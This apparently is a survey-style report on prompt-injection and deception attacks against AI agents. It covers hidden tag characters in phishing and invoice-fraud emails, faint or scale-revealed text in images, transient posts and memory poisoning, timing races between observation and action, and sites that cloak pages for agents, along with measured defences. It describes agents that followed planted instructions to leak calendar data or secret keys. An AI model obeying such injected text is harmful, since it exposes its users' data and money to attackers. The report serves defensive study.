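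Once Microsoft had excluded the flags, the detector found a large phishing campaign. It matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The campaign continued at high volume for about three months, mostly on weekdays. Microsoft examined a sample and found no hidden instructions. The senders had put a single invisible character inside words such as "funding" so that email filters would not recognise them. Invisible characters are therefore a strong sign that something is wrong with an email, but not necessarily that it targets an AI agent.

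Models also differ in what they do with tag characters. Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf* tested Windsurf, a programming agent that lets users choose between models. Windsurf's own SWE-1 model appeared to detect the characters but did not interpret them as instructions, while other models in the product reliably did. A developer can therefore make an agent vulnerable just by switching models.

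### Invoice fraud aimed at email agents

On 22 October 2026 the email security company Sublime Security observed a fraud campaign that combined tag characters with styling. The emails, described in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026), went mainly to financial controllers and carried invoices for about $88,000 from what appeared to be a North American cybersecurity company. The sender posed as a founder or chief executive of the recipient's company and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. A fake chain of earlier replies made the request look routine.

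The email also contained an instruction for any AI agent reading the mailbox to forward the message and its PDF to an address at the target's own company that looked like it belonged to accounts payable. The invoice could then have entered the normal payment process, apparently forwarded by a colleague. The agent would have needed only permission to forward mail, not access to any bank account.

The fraudsters hid the instruction twice, writing it in tag characters and putting those in a white, one-pixel element marked `aria-hidden`. A screenshot or an accessibility tree would have left it out, but extracted text or HTML could have carried it to the model. The double hiding might defeat a scanner that looks for readable commands in tiny text, but a harness that strips either tag characters or hidden elements would still remove the whole instruction.

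Sublime tried the email on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summary, and others recognised the attack and advised reporting it. These were tests, and Trent describes no company whose agent forwarded the invoice.

In June 2026, Scholten and Filar wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the email injections Sublime Security had seen were meant to make security software classify a malicious message as safe. Sublime also describes a sender who hid the text of a genuine newsletter at the bottom of a scam email, hoping a filter would mistake the email for a newsletter. The hidden text contains no instructions, so a search for commands would not find it.

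Hidden-text attacks appear to be rare, even in figures from security companies, which have an interest in making them sound common. According to Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams*, Sublime put them at less than 1% of the traffic it saw. An interviewee who had seen a few dozen examples in one week told IT Brew, "We did not see it work." In October 2026, Mascellino's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails that, like the invoice campaign, were designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants.

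### Faint text in screenshots

Removing hidden elements and invisible characters from a page leaves any words inside its images. In October 2025, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib of Brave, showed how such words could take over Perplexity's Comet browser, which let users take a screenshot of a page and ask the assistant about it. Chaikin and Sahib put instructions in an image in faint light blue on yellow, a combination whose contrast ratio can be as low as about 1.42. When a user took a screenshot, Comet read the instructions and used its browser tools to carry them out.

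They suspected that Comet used optical character recognition to turn pictures of words into text, then passed the text to the model with the user's question. They couldn't confirm this because Comet's code is not public. If they were right, Comet had the same problem as a harness that flattens HTML, because the extracted text would no longer show how faint the words had been.

The same article describes a different flaw in another AI browser, Fellou, which showed some resistance to hidden instructions but followed visible ones. Asking Fellou to open a page was enough to send the page's text to the model. Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated that both attacks were possible at the time but gave no success rates.

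An attacker who makes text harder for people to see can also make it harder for the model to read. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) tested instructions blended into photographs and found that smaller type was less noticeable, but models also missed it more often. Below a certain size, the attack became unreliable.

### Text that appears when software shrinks an image

Attackers can use image scaling to hide text from the user without making it harder for the model to read. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) showed that an attacker can prepare an image whose hidden words appear only after software shrinks it for the model.

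The simplest way to shrink an image to a quarter of its width and height is to keep one pixel out of every 16. An attacker who knows which pixels will be kept can change those and leave the rest alone. The changes appear as specks scattered over about 6% of the full-size image, but they make up the entire smaller version.

Most software uses more sophisticated methods, but these can have a similar weakness. Bicubic scaling calculates each new pixel from 16 old ones and gives some of them much more weight than others. Trail of Bits, a security company, took pictures with large dark areas and brightened the most heavily weighted pixels. When software shrank one of these pictures, the dark background turned red, revealing black letters. The company first had to work out which scaling method each product used, because an image made for one method may not work with another.

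The attack worked on several Google products, including the Gemini web interface, Vertex AI Studio and Google Assistant on an Android phone, and on Genspark, another company's AI agent. In the most serious demonstration, a user gave an ordinary-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, which followed an instruction hidden in the picture and emailed the user's calendar data to the attacker. This relied on a connection to the automation service Zapier, whose default configuration approved every action without asking the user.

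In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how much the effect depends on the amount of shrinking. They generated 300 textured pictures, each 512 pixels square, with an instruction worked into the pattern. An attack counted as successful if a model could not read the instruction at full size but could read it in a smaller copy. Across four commercial models, the average success rate was 58.75% for copies 64 pixels square, 17.68% at 128 pixels, 6.85% at 224 and 5.60% at 336. The study tested only models, so it doesn't show whether a person would have missed the words at full size.

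They also placed the pictures on web pages and let two agents browse them. The agents often noticed the instructions but rarely acted on them. Gemini 3 Flash acted on them in 4.00% of cases, compared with 2.33% for a baseline, and GPT-4o in 3.67%, compared with 1.67%. On 300 pictures, these differences are only five or six cases and could be due to chance.

These results apply to pictures made without knowing how a particular product scales images. Trail of Bits tailored its images to each system. *Chameleon* (2025) repeatedly adjusted each image based on the target model's responses and reported success in 84.5% of attempts, compared with 32.1% for fixed images. Image scaling therefore seems to be a bigger threat from an attacker who can study or repeatedly test the product than from one who posts a single image for any agent to find.

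Trail of Bits recommends that developers limit the size of uploaded images instead of shrinking them or, if they must shrink an image, show the user the version the model will receive. Zhao and colleagues' defence compares the full-size image with nine smaller copies and rejects the image if words appear only in the copies. This cut the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% and rejected none of 70 harmless images. Blurring or recompressing the images made almost no difference.

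### What vendors have changed

The clearest fixes are for tag characters, which software can remove before the model receives the text. Sourcegraph changed its programming agent Amp after learning that it followed invisible instructions, according to Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*. Microsoft's email protection now flags the characters, and the company advises removing them before any AI system reads a message. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* gave Amazon the same advice in July 2025. According to BeyondMachines, however, Google declined to fix a similar problem reported in September 2025 and classified it as social engineering, meaning that the attack works by deceiving the user.

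Perplexity announced that it had fixed the Comet flaw Brave reported in August 2025, according to PPC Land, but Brave found the screenshot problem two months later. Perplexity then built BrowseSafe, a model that checks web pages for injections before the agent acts on them, according to The Decoder. AI News reports that BrowseSafe scored about 0.91 on F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 0.85 when they had time to reason.

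BrowseSafe found that instructions in visible text were harder to detect than those in hidden metadata. Hiding an instruction keeps people from noticing it but gives software something unusual to look for. Filtering, covered below, uses this, so it protects less against an attacker who writes something persuasive in plain view. In an audit of Comet, Trail of Bits found four injection techniques that could extract a user's private Gmail data. The techniques used material such as fake security checks and fake requests from the user.

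## Content that is online only briefly

Transient content is content that is available at an address so briefly that few or no people see it, whether or not anyone planned that. Someone who wants an agent to read something its user won't see can post it in plain view and take it down before any person looks.

A user who suspects that a page has hidden content can still find it in the source code, but once transient content is taken down, there is nothing left at the address to find. Transient content also differs from content that changes, such as a ticket price that rises after the user has looked at it. In that case the user did see the page, but in a different state from the one the agent read.

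Some content appears in a browser only briefly or not at all, even though the server sends it on every request. A script can overwrite part of a page's original HTML almost as soon as the page loads, and a browser discards the body of a redirect without displaying it. An agent that reads the response body can receive both every time, and so can a developer who fetches the address a week later. For security purposes, these cases are closer to hidden content, like the poem on Kind's test page, than to content that is online only briefly.

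Other content disappears for everyone, such as when a pop-up closes, a moderator deletes a post, or an editor reverts a change to a wiki within minutes. A shop's stock endpoint might also accidentally return an error or a test value of zero for half a minute during a software update. An agent that read it then might cancel an order, and nobody could later reconstruct why.

A person watching the screen often sees brief pop-ups that an agent misses. Agents that work from screenshots typically capture the screen only once every three to five seconds, according to *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026). Li and Shi gave several models ten tasks that depended on brief notifications or banners that closed by themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed four, GPT-5.4 two and Gemini 2.5 Flash none. With software that captured the screen between steps, they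 completed nine, eight and nine. The software also gave the models a list of the page's elements, so the extra captures may not explain the whole improvement. Such software would also let an agent read a planted message that it would otherwise have missed.

### The odds of catching it

An agent that monitors an address usually polls it, which means requesting it again at regular intervals. If the agent polls every T seconds, and content appears at a random moment and stays up for d seconds, the next poll is equally likely to come at any point in the T seconds after the content appears. The agent retrieves the content if that poll comes within the first d seconds, so the probability is min(1, d/T). An agent that polls every five minutes has a 30/300, or 10%, chance of retrieving content that stays up for 30 seconds.

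If content is online for 30 seconds, an agent that polls every five minutes has a 10% chance of seeing it. With ten such agents polling on independent schedules, the chance that at least one sees it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Ten agents that all poll at the same moment do no better than one. Spacing their polls 30 seconds apart guarantees that one of them sees the content.

A person who opens the page for two minutes at a random time each day has about a 0.17% chance per day of having it open while the content is online. The visit overlaps with the content if it starts between two minutes before the content appears and the moment it disappears, a window of 150 of the day's 86,400 seconds. This assumes that the page updates itself while it is open. If it has to be reloaded, the visit must start during the 30 seconds the content is online, and the chance falls to 0.035%.

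The last column below shows what happens if the content comes back for 30 seconds at a random time every day for a month.

| Who is looking | Chance of catching it once | Chance over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| A person, for two minutes a day | 0.17% | 5% |
| One agent polling every five minutes | 10% | 96% |
| Ten such agents, polling independently | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| A subscriber to a live feed | 100% | 100% |

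A live feed sends each item to its subscribers as soon as it appears, so a connected agent receives a post even if its author deletes it right away. The author may then send a deletion notice, but the agent may already have acted on the post.

These figures apply only if the timing is random. An attacker who knows when an agent polls can post content just before and delete it just after, so a fixed polling schedule is a weakness.

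### What the agent keeps after the source has gone

A page can affect an agent that reads it only once, because agents store what they read. The page stays in the model's context window for at least part of the session, and the harness may cache a copy to avoid fetching it again. Many agents also write notes. In Li and Shi's system, for example, the model describes anything new on the screen in a sentence or two, and the harness keeps that text, including any numbers the model misread, after discarding the images.

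An agent with long-term memory can carry the content into later sessions. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the claim as a preference might leak every later one.

One benchmark tests whether text that an agent reads once can affect it in later sessions. It adds an attacker's text to the result of a single tool call, then lets the agent carry on with ordinary tasks. Each new session begins with a fresh context window, so the text can affect the agent only through memory. The benchmark has 155 sequences of tasks, the longest with 60 sessions, and covers five memory systems. All five were vulnerable, though to very different degrees. Rewriting the text to suit a particular memory system raised the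 attack's success by about 2% to 31%.

Yang and colleagues also distinguish two ways the text can survive. The original entry may stay in memory until the agent retrieves it, or the agent may act on it and record what it did, creating new entries that repeat the attacker's request. In the second case, deleting the original entry would not be enough to remove the request.

Users are less likely to notice any of this when the agent checks sources in the background. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, has a heartbeat feature that wakes the agent at intervals to look at email, news feeds and other sources. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined the version of 24 January 2026. Heartbeat ran in the same session as the user's conversation, and by default the chat window showed nothing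 when the agent decided nothing needed attention.

Zhang and colleagues built a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for agents, and planted false claims about software security, finance and academic references. The posts contained no instructions, but the agents' routine saving wrote the claims into long-term memory at rates of up to 91%, and the claims influenced answers in later sessions at rates of up to 76%. Some false claims still reached later sessions when the agents browsed a more realistic mixture of posts. In February 2026 a contributor proposed removing uneventful background checks from the session record. Zhang and colleagues argue that this helps but leaves the shared session in place.

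The memory often kept a claim without its source, so the agent could later present it as its own knowledge. If the original post is also gone, the user has no link or page to check. Only a saved copy of what the agent read (covered in a later section) would show where the claim came from.

### The attack on Wikipedia snapshots

The best-documented attack based on short-lived content predates most web agents and targets the data used to train models. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) points out that developers usually train on periodic snapshots of Wikipedia rather than the live site. Editors might remove a malicious edit within minutes, but if the article is copied into a snapshot first, the edit stays there permanently.

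Wikipedia made its English snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month and published their progress live. It copied articles in a fixed order at a nearly constant speed, so an article copied seven hours into one snapshot would be copied about seven hours into the next. Carlini and colleagues could predict when most articles would be copied to within about 30 minutes, though the true times were themselves uncertain by roughly another 30 minutes. About 32% of the reversions they studied came more than an hour after the edit.

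Combining the two, they estimated that an attacker could get a malicious edit into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. For 35 other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and it was often higher than for English because smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy and are easier to predict. They calculated these figures without making any edits. In practice Wikipedia would probably block an account or address that tried this on a large scale, but the estimate allows only one attempt per article, and a determined attacker could try again.

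Researchers have proposed two ways to keep bad edits out of Wikipedia snapshots. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours, which would protect about 90% of them if editors took 2.5 hours to catch a bad edit. It could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. When editors revert an edit, they do so within five minutes about half the time and within a day 90% of the time, so the delay would cut the vandalism left in a snapshot to a fifth.

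Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the vulnerability before the paper came out, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots. It reports more progress against a related attack, in which someone buys an expired domain and replaces the images that a dataset links to. Six image datasets added hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents, so that anyone downloading an image can check that it is the original. Images with harmless changes also fail this check. Of 2.9 million images from one dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched. Hashes would not have helped with Wikipedia, because a snapshot that was already poisoned when its hash was calculated would still pass the check.

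Both Wikipedia defences also apply to agents that monitor websites. Polling at irregular times makes it harder for an attacker to time a brief post so that the agent reads it, and waiting before acting on new content gives moderators time to remove it.

### Evidence from real websites

None of these studies documents a real attacker who posted instructions briefly to catch agents. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found had been online for months. This is only weak evidence that attackers rarely use short-lived injections, because a web crawl fetches each page too infrequently to catch most of them. If it fetches a page once a month, an injection that lasts an hour has a 1 in 720 chance of being there at the time.

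The crawl data are therefore weak evidence of how common transient injections are. Such injections may be rare, because an attacker who controls a site reaches more agents by leaving the text up and can hide it from people with CSS. An attacker who fears an investigation has more reason to take it down quickly. On a moderated platform, moderators may remove the post anyway. Measuring how common transient injections are would require polling many such platforms every few minutes or examining what deployed agents received.

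### When the page changes while the agent is thinking

An agent can also read a page correctly, spend several seconds choosing an action, and then act on a page that has since changed. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. In the classic example, a program checks whether it may open a file, but an attacker replaces it with another file of the same name before the program opens it.

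Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied the flaw that arises when an agent reads something with one tool and acts on it with another. Across 66 tasks, their combined defences cut the share of vulnerable runs from 12% to 8%. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a review from July 2026, listed only one other paper on the subject, a study of agents that use browsers.

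That study is by Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*. They call the time between the agent's observation and its action the check-to-use window. Write s_c for the state of the page when the agent observes it, s_u for its state when the agent acts, and Bind(a, s) for the element or value that action a refers to in state s. The agent is vulnerable when

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u).

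A page can change after an agent has chosen an action but before it acts, so the action has a different effect. On the Forbes home page, for instance, an advertisement can load late and cover part of the area that the agent has already decided to click, so the click opens the advertisement. This can happen without an attack, but a hostile site can also time such a change deliberately.

The DynWeb benchmark has 14 test cases, nine on purpose-built pages and five on real websites, including eBay and Yahoo Finance. The cases are grouped by what changes, and ten open-source agents were run on all of them.

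| What changes | Example | What goes wrong | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The interface | A subscription pop-up covers the button the agent chose | The agent clicks the pop-up | 7 of 10 |
| The data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 | The agent buys it despite a $600 limit | 10 of 10 |
| Whether a step is still valid | A one-time password expires | The login fails, perhaps repeatedly | 10 of 10 |

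The agents failed in 125 of 140 combinations of agent and case. Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser Use withstood interface changes because they attach a click to a particular element, so the click either reaches that element or fails. The other seven click a screen position, whatever is there by then. Midscene was one of the seven even though it receives structured page data, so reading the DOM does not help an agent that still clicks by position.

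Some of the tests are strict. An agent failed the Yahoo Finance case if the share price it reported had since been updated. The price changes every few seconds, so a person reading it aloud could also fail. The expiry cases mostly show that agents are slow. The ticket and pop-up cases are more worrying because the agent does something its user had ruled out or never asked for.

### Checking again just before acting

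Jiang and colleagues' defence, pre-execution validation, starts two monitors when the agent observes the page. One records changes to the DOM, such as new elements, altered text or a disabled button, and the other records changes in the size of visible elements. Just before the agent acts, the harness checks both records. If both are empty, the action goes ahead; otherwise the harness cancels it and tells the user that the page has changed.

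They tested this on one agent, OpenAI's sample application for computer use, running each of the 14 cases ten times. Without validation, every case produced a failure, and a prompt warning the model about page updates made no difference. Validation prevented failures in all 14 cases and added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. The agent avoided the wrong action but did not necessarily finish the task. For example, cancelling an attempt to submit an expired password still leaves the user logged out.

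A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the final check and the action, compared with a planning time of around 10 seconds. To test whether an attacker could change the page within that gap, Jiang and colleagues ran 1,000 trials in which the page changed after 13 seconds and 1,000 in which it changed at a random time between 10 and 15 seconds. The attack worked twice in the first set and three times in the second. Under their simplified model, in which planning is equally likely to take any time from 10 to 15 seconds, the attack could succeed up to 2.6% of the time (0.13/5). They note that real planning times don't have such clear limits, which may explain why the attack did worse. Even a 0.2% success rate could matter on a page that thousands of agents visit.

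False alarms are probably the larger practical problem. Many sites refresh advertisements and widgets constantly, and the monitors can't always distinguish these updates from changes that affect the action. An agent that stopped for each one would be tiresome to use on a news site. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026), a small model monitors the screen and classifies whether a change matters, for example because a dialog has appeared or the button has gone. If it does, the harness interrupts the main model's reasoning or discards its planned action, and the agent checks the screen again without involving the user. On 49 web tasks with changing pages, this raised a large model's success rate from 39.5% to 44.2%.

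However, watching the screen can miss attacks that don't visibly change it. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured an average of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and action over ten desktop tasks. Xu's defence takes a second screenshot just before the click, compares it with the first, and checks for new windows. It stopped all 180 attacks that used visible windows or pop-ups. But when the attack placed a transparent layer over a web page, the two screenshots looked the same, and 44 of 45 attacks succeeded. The attacker could already run code on the user's computer, which a website normally can't do. Still, a hostile site can add a transparent layer to its own page, and Su and colleagues' watcher, which also checks only pixels, would presumably miss it. Xu recommends checking the DOM as well.

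Closing the window completely would need help from browser makers. Jiang and colleagues suggest letting an agent submit an action with a condition, such as "click this button only if the price is still $500". The browser would check the condition and click in a single step, so the page couldn't change in between.

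## Pages that show agents something different

Agent-targeted cloaking means serving an agent different content from what a person's browser would get at the same address at the same moment. It takes one rule on the server, which checks who is requesting the page and chooses which version to send.

Cloaking sends agents text that is missing from the browser's copy of the page, whereas hidden text is in the source code that every visitor receives. JFrog's *New Invisible Attack Creates Parallel Poisoned Web Only for AI Agents* points out that scanning what people receive will therefore miss cloaked text, and that the agent can't detect the switch either, because it has only its own copy. A site that refuses an agent altogether isn't cloaking, since the agent gets an error that it can report. A site that openly offers a Markdown version of its pages isn't cloaking either, as long as anyone who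 asks for that version gets the same one.

Sites first used cloaking to deceive search engines, showing the crawler a page written to rank well and visitors a different one. People who clicked the search result saw the second page and could notice the mismatch. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* observes that an agent's user doesn't get that chance, because the agent reads the page and the user sees only its answer. A user who opens the cited address to check will get the human version, and may well conclude that the agent made something up.

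### How a site recognises an agent

Many agents identify themselves in the User-Agent header of each request. OpenAI, for example, uses ChatGPT-User when it fetches a page during a conversation, OAI-SearchBot for its search index and GPTBot for training data. Any program can send any name, so vendors also publish the network addresses their fetchers use, and a site can check a request against the list. An agent without a published address may still stand out if it runs in a cloud data centre, since few people browse from one.

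The way a client sets up an encrypted connection can also help a site identify it. The client sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, and the contents and order of that list vary between programs. Lane (2026), in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, seems to have run into such a check on TIME magazine's website. The site refused requests that Lane sent with curl under the names GPTBot, ChatGPT-User and Claude-User. Lane worked out a plausible commercial reason for the refusals, but then requests under the same names got through from a Python program. Changing the headers made no difference, so the encryption list was the most likely cause. Lane concluded that the test had measured how the site responded to curl, not TIME's policy.

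Once a page has loaded, its scripts can look for traces of automation software and record how the visitor types and moves the mouse. Kang and colleagues ran six agents 30 times each through a seven-page test site and compared them with people and three conventional crawlers. In 89% of its requests, Browser Use sent header combinations that no real browser produces. AutoGen and Skyvern filled in forms with almost no keystrokes. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT looked nearly identical at the network level but differed in their typing and mouse movements.

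A simple classifier that used all these signals identified every type of visitor correctly, but this result comes from one site and one set of instructions. After three requests, its F1 score was just over 60%, so a site that has to choose a page immediately would make many mistakes unless the agent gives its name. Some of the signals may not come from the agent itself. For example, the order of encryption methods probably depended on the computer the agent was running on.

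### The JFrog and SPLX demonstrations

In *A Whole New World*, Zychlinski (2025), who works at the software company JFrog, showed how an attacker could use this. He built an internal website with a page of API documentation. People saw the documentation, but agents saw a page telling them to authenticate first with a secret key stored on the user's computer. The programming agent Cursor followed this instruction with all three models tested, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The site could then return the real documentation, so that the agent finished its task and the user saw nothing wrong.

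The paper doesn't report the number of attempts, and it has no comparison in which people and agents received the same page. The cloaking hid the request from people, but it probably didn't make the models more likely to reveal the key.

A month later, *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025), by the security company SPLX, described a similar attack that used false information. SPLX made a website for a fictional designer. Ordinary browsers got a normal portfolio, but any request that named an AI tool got a page accusing the designer of sabotage and ethical violations. OpenAI's Atlas browser and other AI tools repeated the accusations.

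SPLX also put five fictional résumés online and served AI tools an inflated version of one of them. Atlas gave that candidate 88 points out of 100 and ranked her first. When SPLX gave the same model local copies of the résumés as people see them, she scored 26 and came last, while the other four scores stayed the same.

SPLX reports only one ranking for each version. The designer was also an easy target, because nothing else on the web could contradict the page. An agent asked about a well-known person would have other sources. Both companies controlled the sites they tested, so neither demonstration shows how often real sites show agents different content.

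### Telling cloaking from ordinary changes

*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* looked for cloaking on real sites in October 2026, using a measurement system called PARALLAX. The main difficulty is that two copies of a page often differ for harmless reasons, such as a rotating headline. PARALLAX therefore requests each page 18 times within a minute or two. Three are plain Chrome requests, sent at the start, at the end and at a random point in between. Another 14 copy Chrome's connection fingerprint but give a different name, and the last keeps Chrome's name but asks for Markdown.

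Let d be the difference between two copies, measured as the share of all their five-word sequences that appear in only one of them. If B1 and B2 are the first and last Chrome copies and A is the agent's copy, then

displacement = min(d(B1, A), d(B2, A)) − d(B1, B2).

Suppose a headline changes between the two Chrome requests, so that d(B1, B2) is 0.04, and the agent's copy differs from the closer of the two by 0.30. The displacement is 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26, which is above the threshold of 0.05, so PARALLAX flags the page. A separate measure counts the words in sentences that appear in the agent's copy but in neither Chrome copy, including hidden text and comments, and subtracts the page's normal turnover. It catches short additions to long pages, which barely change the displacement.

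The Chrome request in the middle checks for false alarms, because a site has no reason to treat it differently from the other two. PARALLAX flagged it as altered on 0.9% of sites. A plain text comparison flagged it on 7.2%, close to the 7.7% to 8.9% it flagged for AI agents, so that method would have been useless for finding cloaking. When the researchers planted changes on test pages, PARALLAX found 97% of them, but only 42% of the smallest deletions.

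### Most of the difference is refusal

The researchers started with the 10,000 most popular domains. They dropped those that sent Chrome no usable page and merged duplicates, which left 4,705 sites. The table compares how these sites treated some of the names with how they treated Chrome.

| Name in the request | Refused | Sent altered content |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome (the middle request) | 0.2% | 0.9% |
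| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| An unknown bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| Perplexity-User | 20.3% | 3.4% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| ClaudeBot | 27.8% | 4.1% |

The name a bot gives clearly affects whether sites let it in, since an unknown bot got through far more often than ChatGPT-User. But sites refused Googlebot as often as ChatGPT-User, which suggests they weren't mainly objecting to AI. They probably refused both because the names were false. The requests came from a university network, and many sites reject a request that claims to be Googlebot but comes from an address Google doesn't use.

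The researchers had Anthropic's own fetcher try to open 180 pages that sites had refused to serve to their imitation of Claude-User. The real fetcher uses the same name but sends it from a published address. It received 77% of the pages and declined to open another 14%, for instance because the site's robots.txt file disallows crawlers. The sites blocked only 2%. The refusal rate in the table is therefore an upper limit for Anthropic's fetcher. The researchers did not test other vendors' fetchers this way, so the 21% for ChatGPT-User may also be too high, but nobody has measured by how much.

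Site owners don't make most of these decisions page by page. Cloudflare and Akamai, whose networks relay traffic between websites and their visitors, serve 49% of the sites but account for 75% of the refusals. When ChatGPT-User and similar fetchers were refused, 88% of the refusals came from sites whose robots.txt didn't forbid those fetchers.

This arrangement penalises small developers for identifying their agents honestly, because they have no published addresses to confirm who they are. When sites refused the researchers' program under an AI name, it got the page 61% of the time by calling itself Chrome. Zychlinski recommends that agents vary their fingerprints to blend in with human visitors, which would make cloaking harder but would also prevent sites from refusing unwanted agents. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* argues instead for signed requests, which would let any developer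 prove who sent them.

Less popular sites refused agents less often. The researchers sampled 6,000 domains ranked between 10,000 and one million and got usable results from 2,047 sites. These sites refused agents fetching a page for a user only 8% to 11% of the time. They refused training crawlers 20% to 22% of the time, about as often as the popular sites refused a fetcher.

### What agents received that browsers did not

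Most of the 4.6% of sites that altered content for ChatGPT-User were not targeting AI. An unknown bot also got altered content on 2.9% of sites, typically a shorter or simpler page that the site sends to anything it doesn't recognise as a browser. A few of the remaining sites help agents by running their scripts on the server and sending crawlers the finished page, so an agent that can't run scripts still gets the text people see.

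Only four sites sent text addressed to AI agents that browsers never received. Two served documentation written for programming agents, and one began its documentation with a preamble for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, included a bank's sponsored copy in the page it sent to AI agents but not in the version it sent to browsers and Googlebot.

This matches what Schmalbach (2026), in *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, had found in August. Schmalbach requested one TIME article repeatedly, changing only the User-Agent. Chrome, Safari and Googlebot got 303 KB of HTML, while ClaudeBot, PerplexityBot and OAI-SearchBot got 13 KB of Markdown. On TIME's list of the best inventions of 2025, the Markdown version also had questions and answers about Ally Bank that did not appear in the version for people. The questions resembled ones a person might ask a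 chatbot, such as which banks offer early direct deposit, and the answers used the bank's own marketing language. A line at the top labelled the questions and answers as sponsored content.

Lane found such advertisements on about a quarter of the TIME pages tested. They came before the article and made up 41% to 70% of the page. Lane's main objection is that the label won't stay with the advertisement. Search systems for language models often split a page into chunks and retrieve only the relevant ones, so a chunk from the middle of the advertisement would contain the bank's claims without the label, and the claims would appear to come from TIME.

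According to The Media Copilot's *Can publishers sell ads to bots?* (2026), a start-up called Oasy keeps each advertising message and its label in a single chunk so that the model receives both. (The Media Copilot runs Oasy's advertisements on its site.) However, Fast Company Middle East notes that no settled standard requires an AI system to pass the label on to the user.

### How much altered pages change an agent's answers

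The researchers also tested whether these differences affect what users learn. Six open models summarised each of 331 altered pages and 38 refusals and answered a question about the site. Each model did this once from the agent's copy and once from each of two browser copies. Another model judged whether a user would get materially different information. Answers from the two browser copies differed materially up to 25% of the time, so the researchers subtracted that background rate.

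Pages with text removed changed the answer in 61% to 78% more cases than the background, depending on the model, and pages with text replaced did so in 31% to 60% more. Refusals had the largest effect, at 83% to 100%, because the model was trying to answer from a block page. These figures apply only to pages that PARALLAX had already flagged, so an agent browsing normally would meet the problem far less often. A changed answer also isn't necessarily wrong. Still, an agent that answers from a block page without saying so serves its user badly, and on popular sites this risk is much more common than a cloaked instruction.

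### Markdown versions and llms.txt

Far more text written for models is available to anyone who asks for it. Some sites return Markdown to any client that requests it in its headers, as Claude Code's fetching tool does. Many sites also publish an llms.txt file at a standard address, which describes the site for language models. Of the 6,648 domains that returned a page to Chrome, 1,144 (17%) had one.

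Most of this is ordinary description, but about 70 sites used their llms.txt file to try to steer the model, with instructions on how to describe the company, which of the site's pages to prefer over other sources, or which of its products to recommend. Three sites put similar instructions in their Markdown versions. Two were documentation sites that told agents to trust the page over what they had learned in training, and the third was a company site that listed categories in which AI assistants should not place the company.

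To measure the effect, the researchers took 66 of the llms.txt instructions and wrote 118 questions whose answers the instructions might influence. Models gave the answer the site wanted 56.9% of the time when the instruction was in the file and 50.0% when it wasn't. The increase is modest, but a company only has to add text to a file to get it. The 50.0% baseline is unsurprising, since a company's home page usually argues for the same answer. A system prompt that warned the models not to trust retrieved content lowered both rates but left the gap almost unchanged, at 6.7 percentage points.

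### When a machine version becomes deception

Publishers have understandable reasons for treating agents differently, since bots cost money to serve and may send few readers back. Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers* quotes someone in the industry saying that the savings from blocking bots can nearly pay for the blocking software. TIME gets more visits from bots than from people on most days, according to Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*. The magazine made Markdown versions of its pages in the hope of appearing in more AI answers, then added advertisements to earn money from the traffic.

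Other owners don't want agents. Siebenmann's *You appear to be an AI crawler or using an AI agent* (2026) tells agents that the site blocks them, explains why and gives a way to report mistakes. *Webmaster! It's time to serve slop to AI crawlers* (2026) recommends serving decoy text to bots that overload small sites. The decoys are meant for companies that scrape the web, but a site that can't distinguish a training crawler from an agent fetching a page for a user may serve the decoys to both.

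A version of a page for machines is deceptive when it would lead the user to believe something that the human version would not, and the user has no practical way of finding out. SPLX's false profile of the designer clearly meets this definition, whatever the site's motive. Changing only the format, such as serving an article's facts in Markdown, isn't deceptive.

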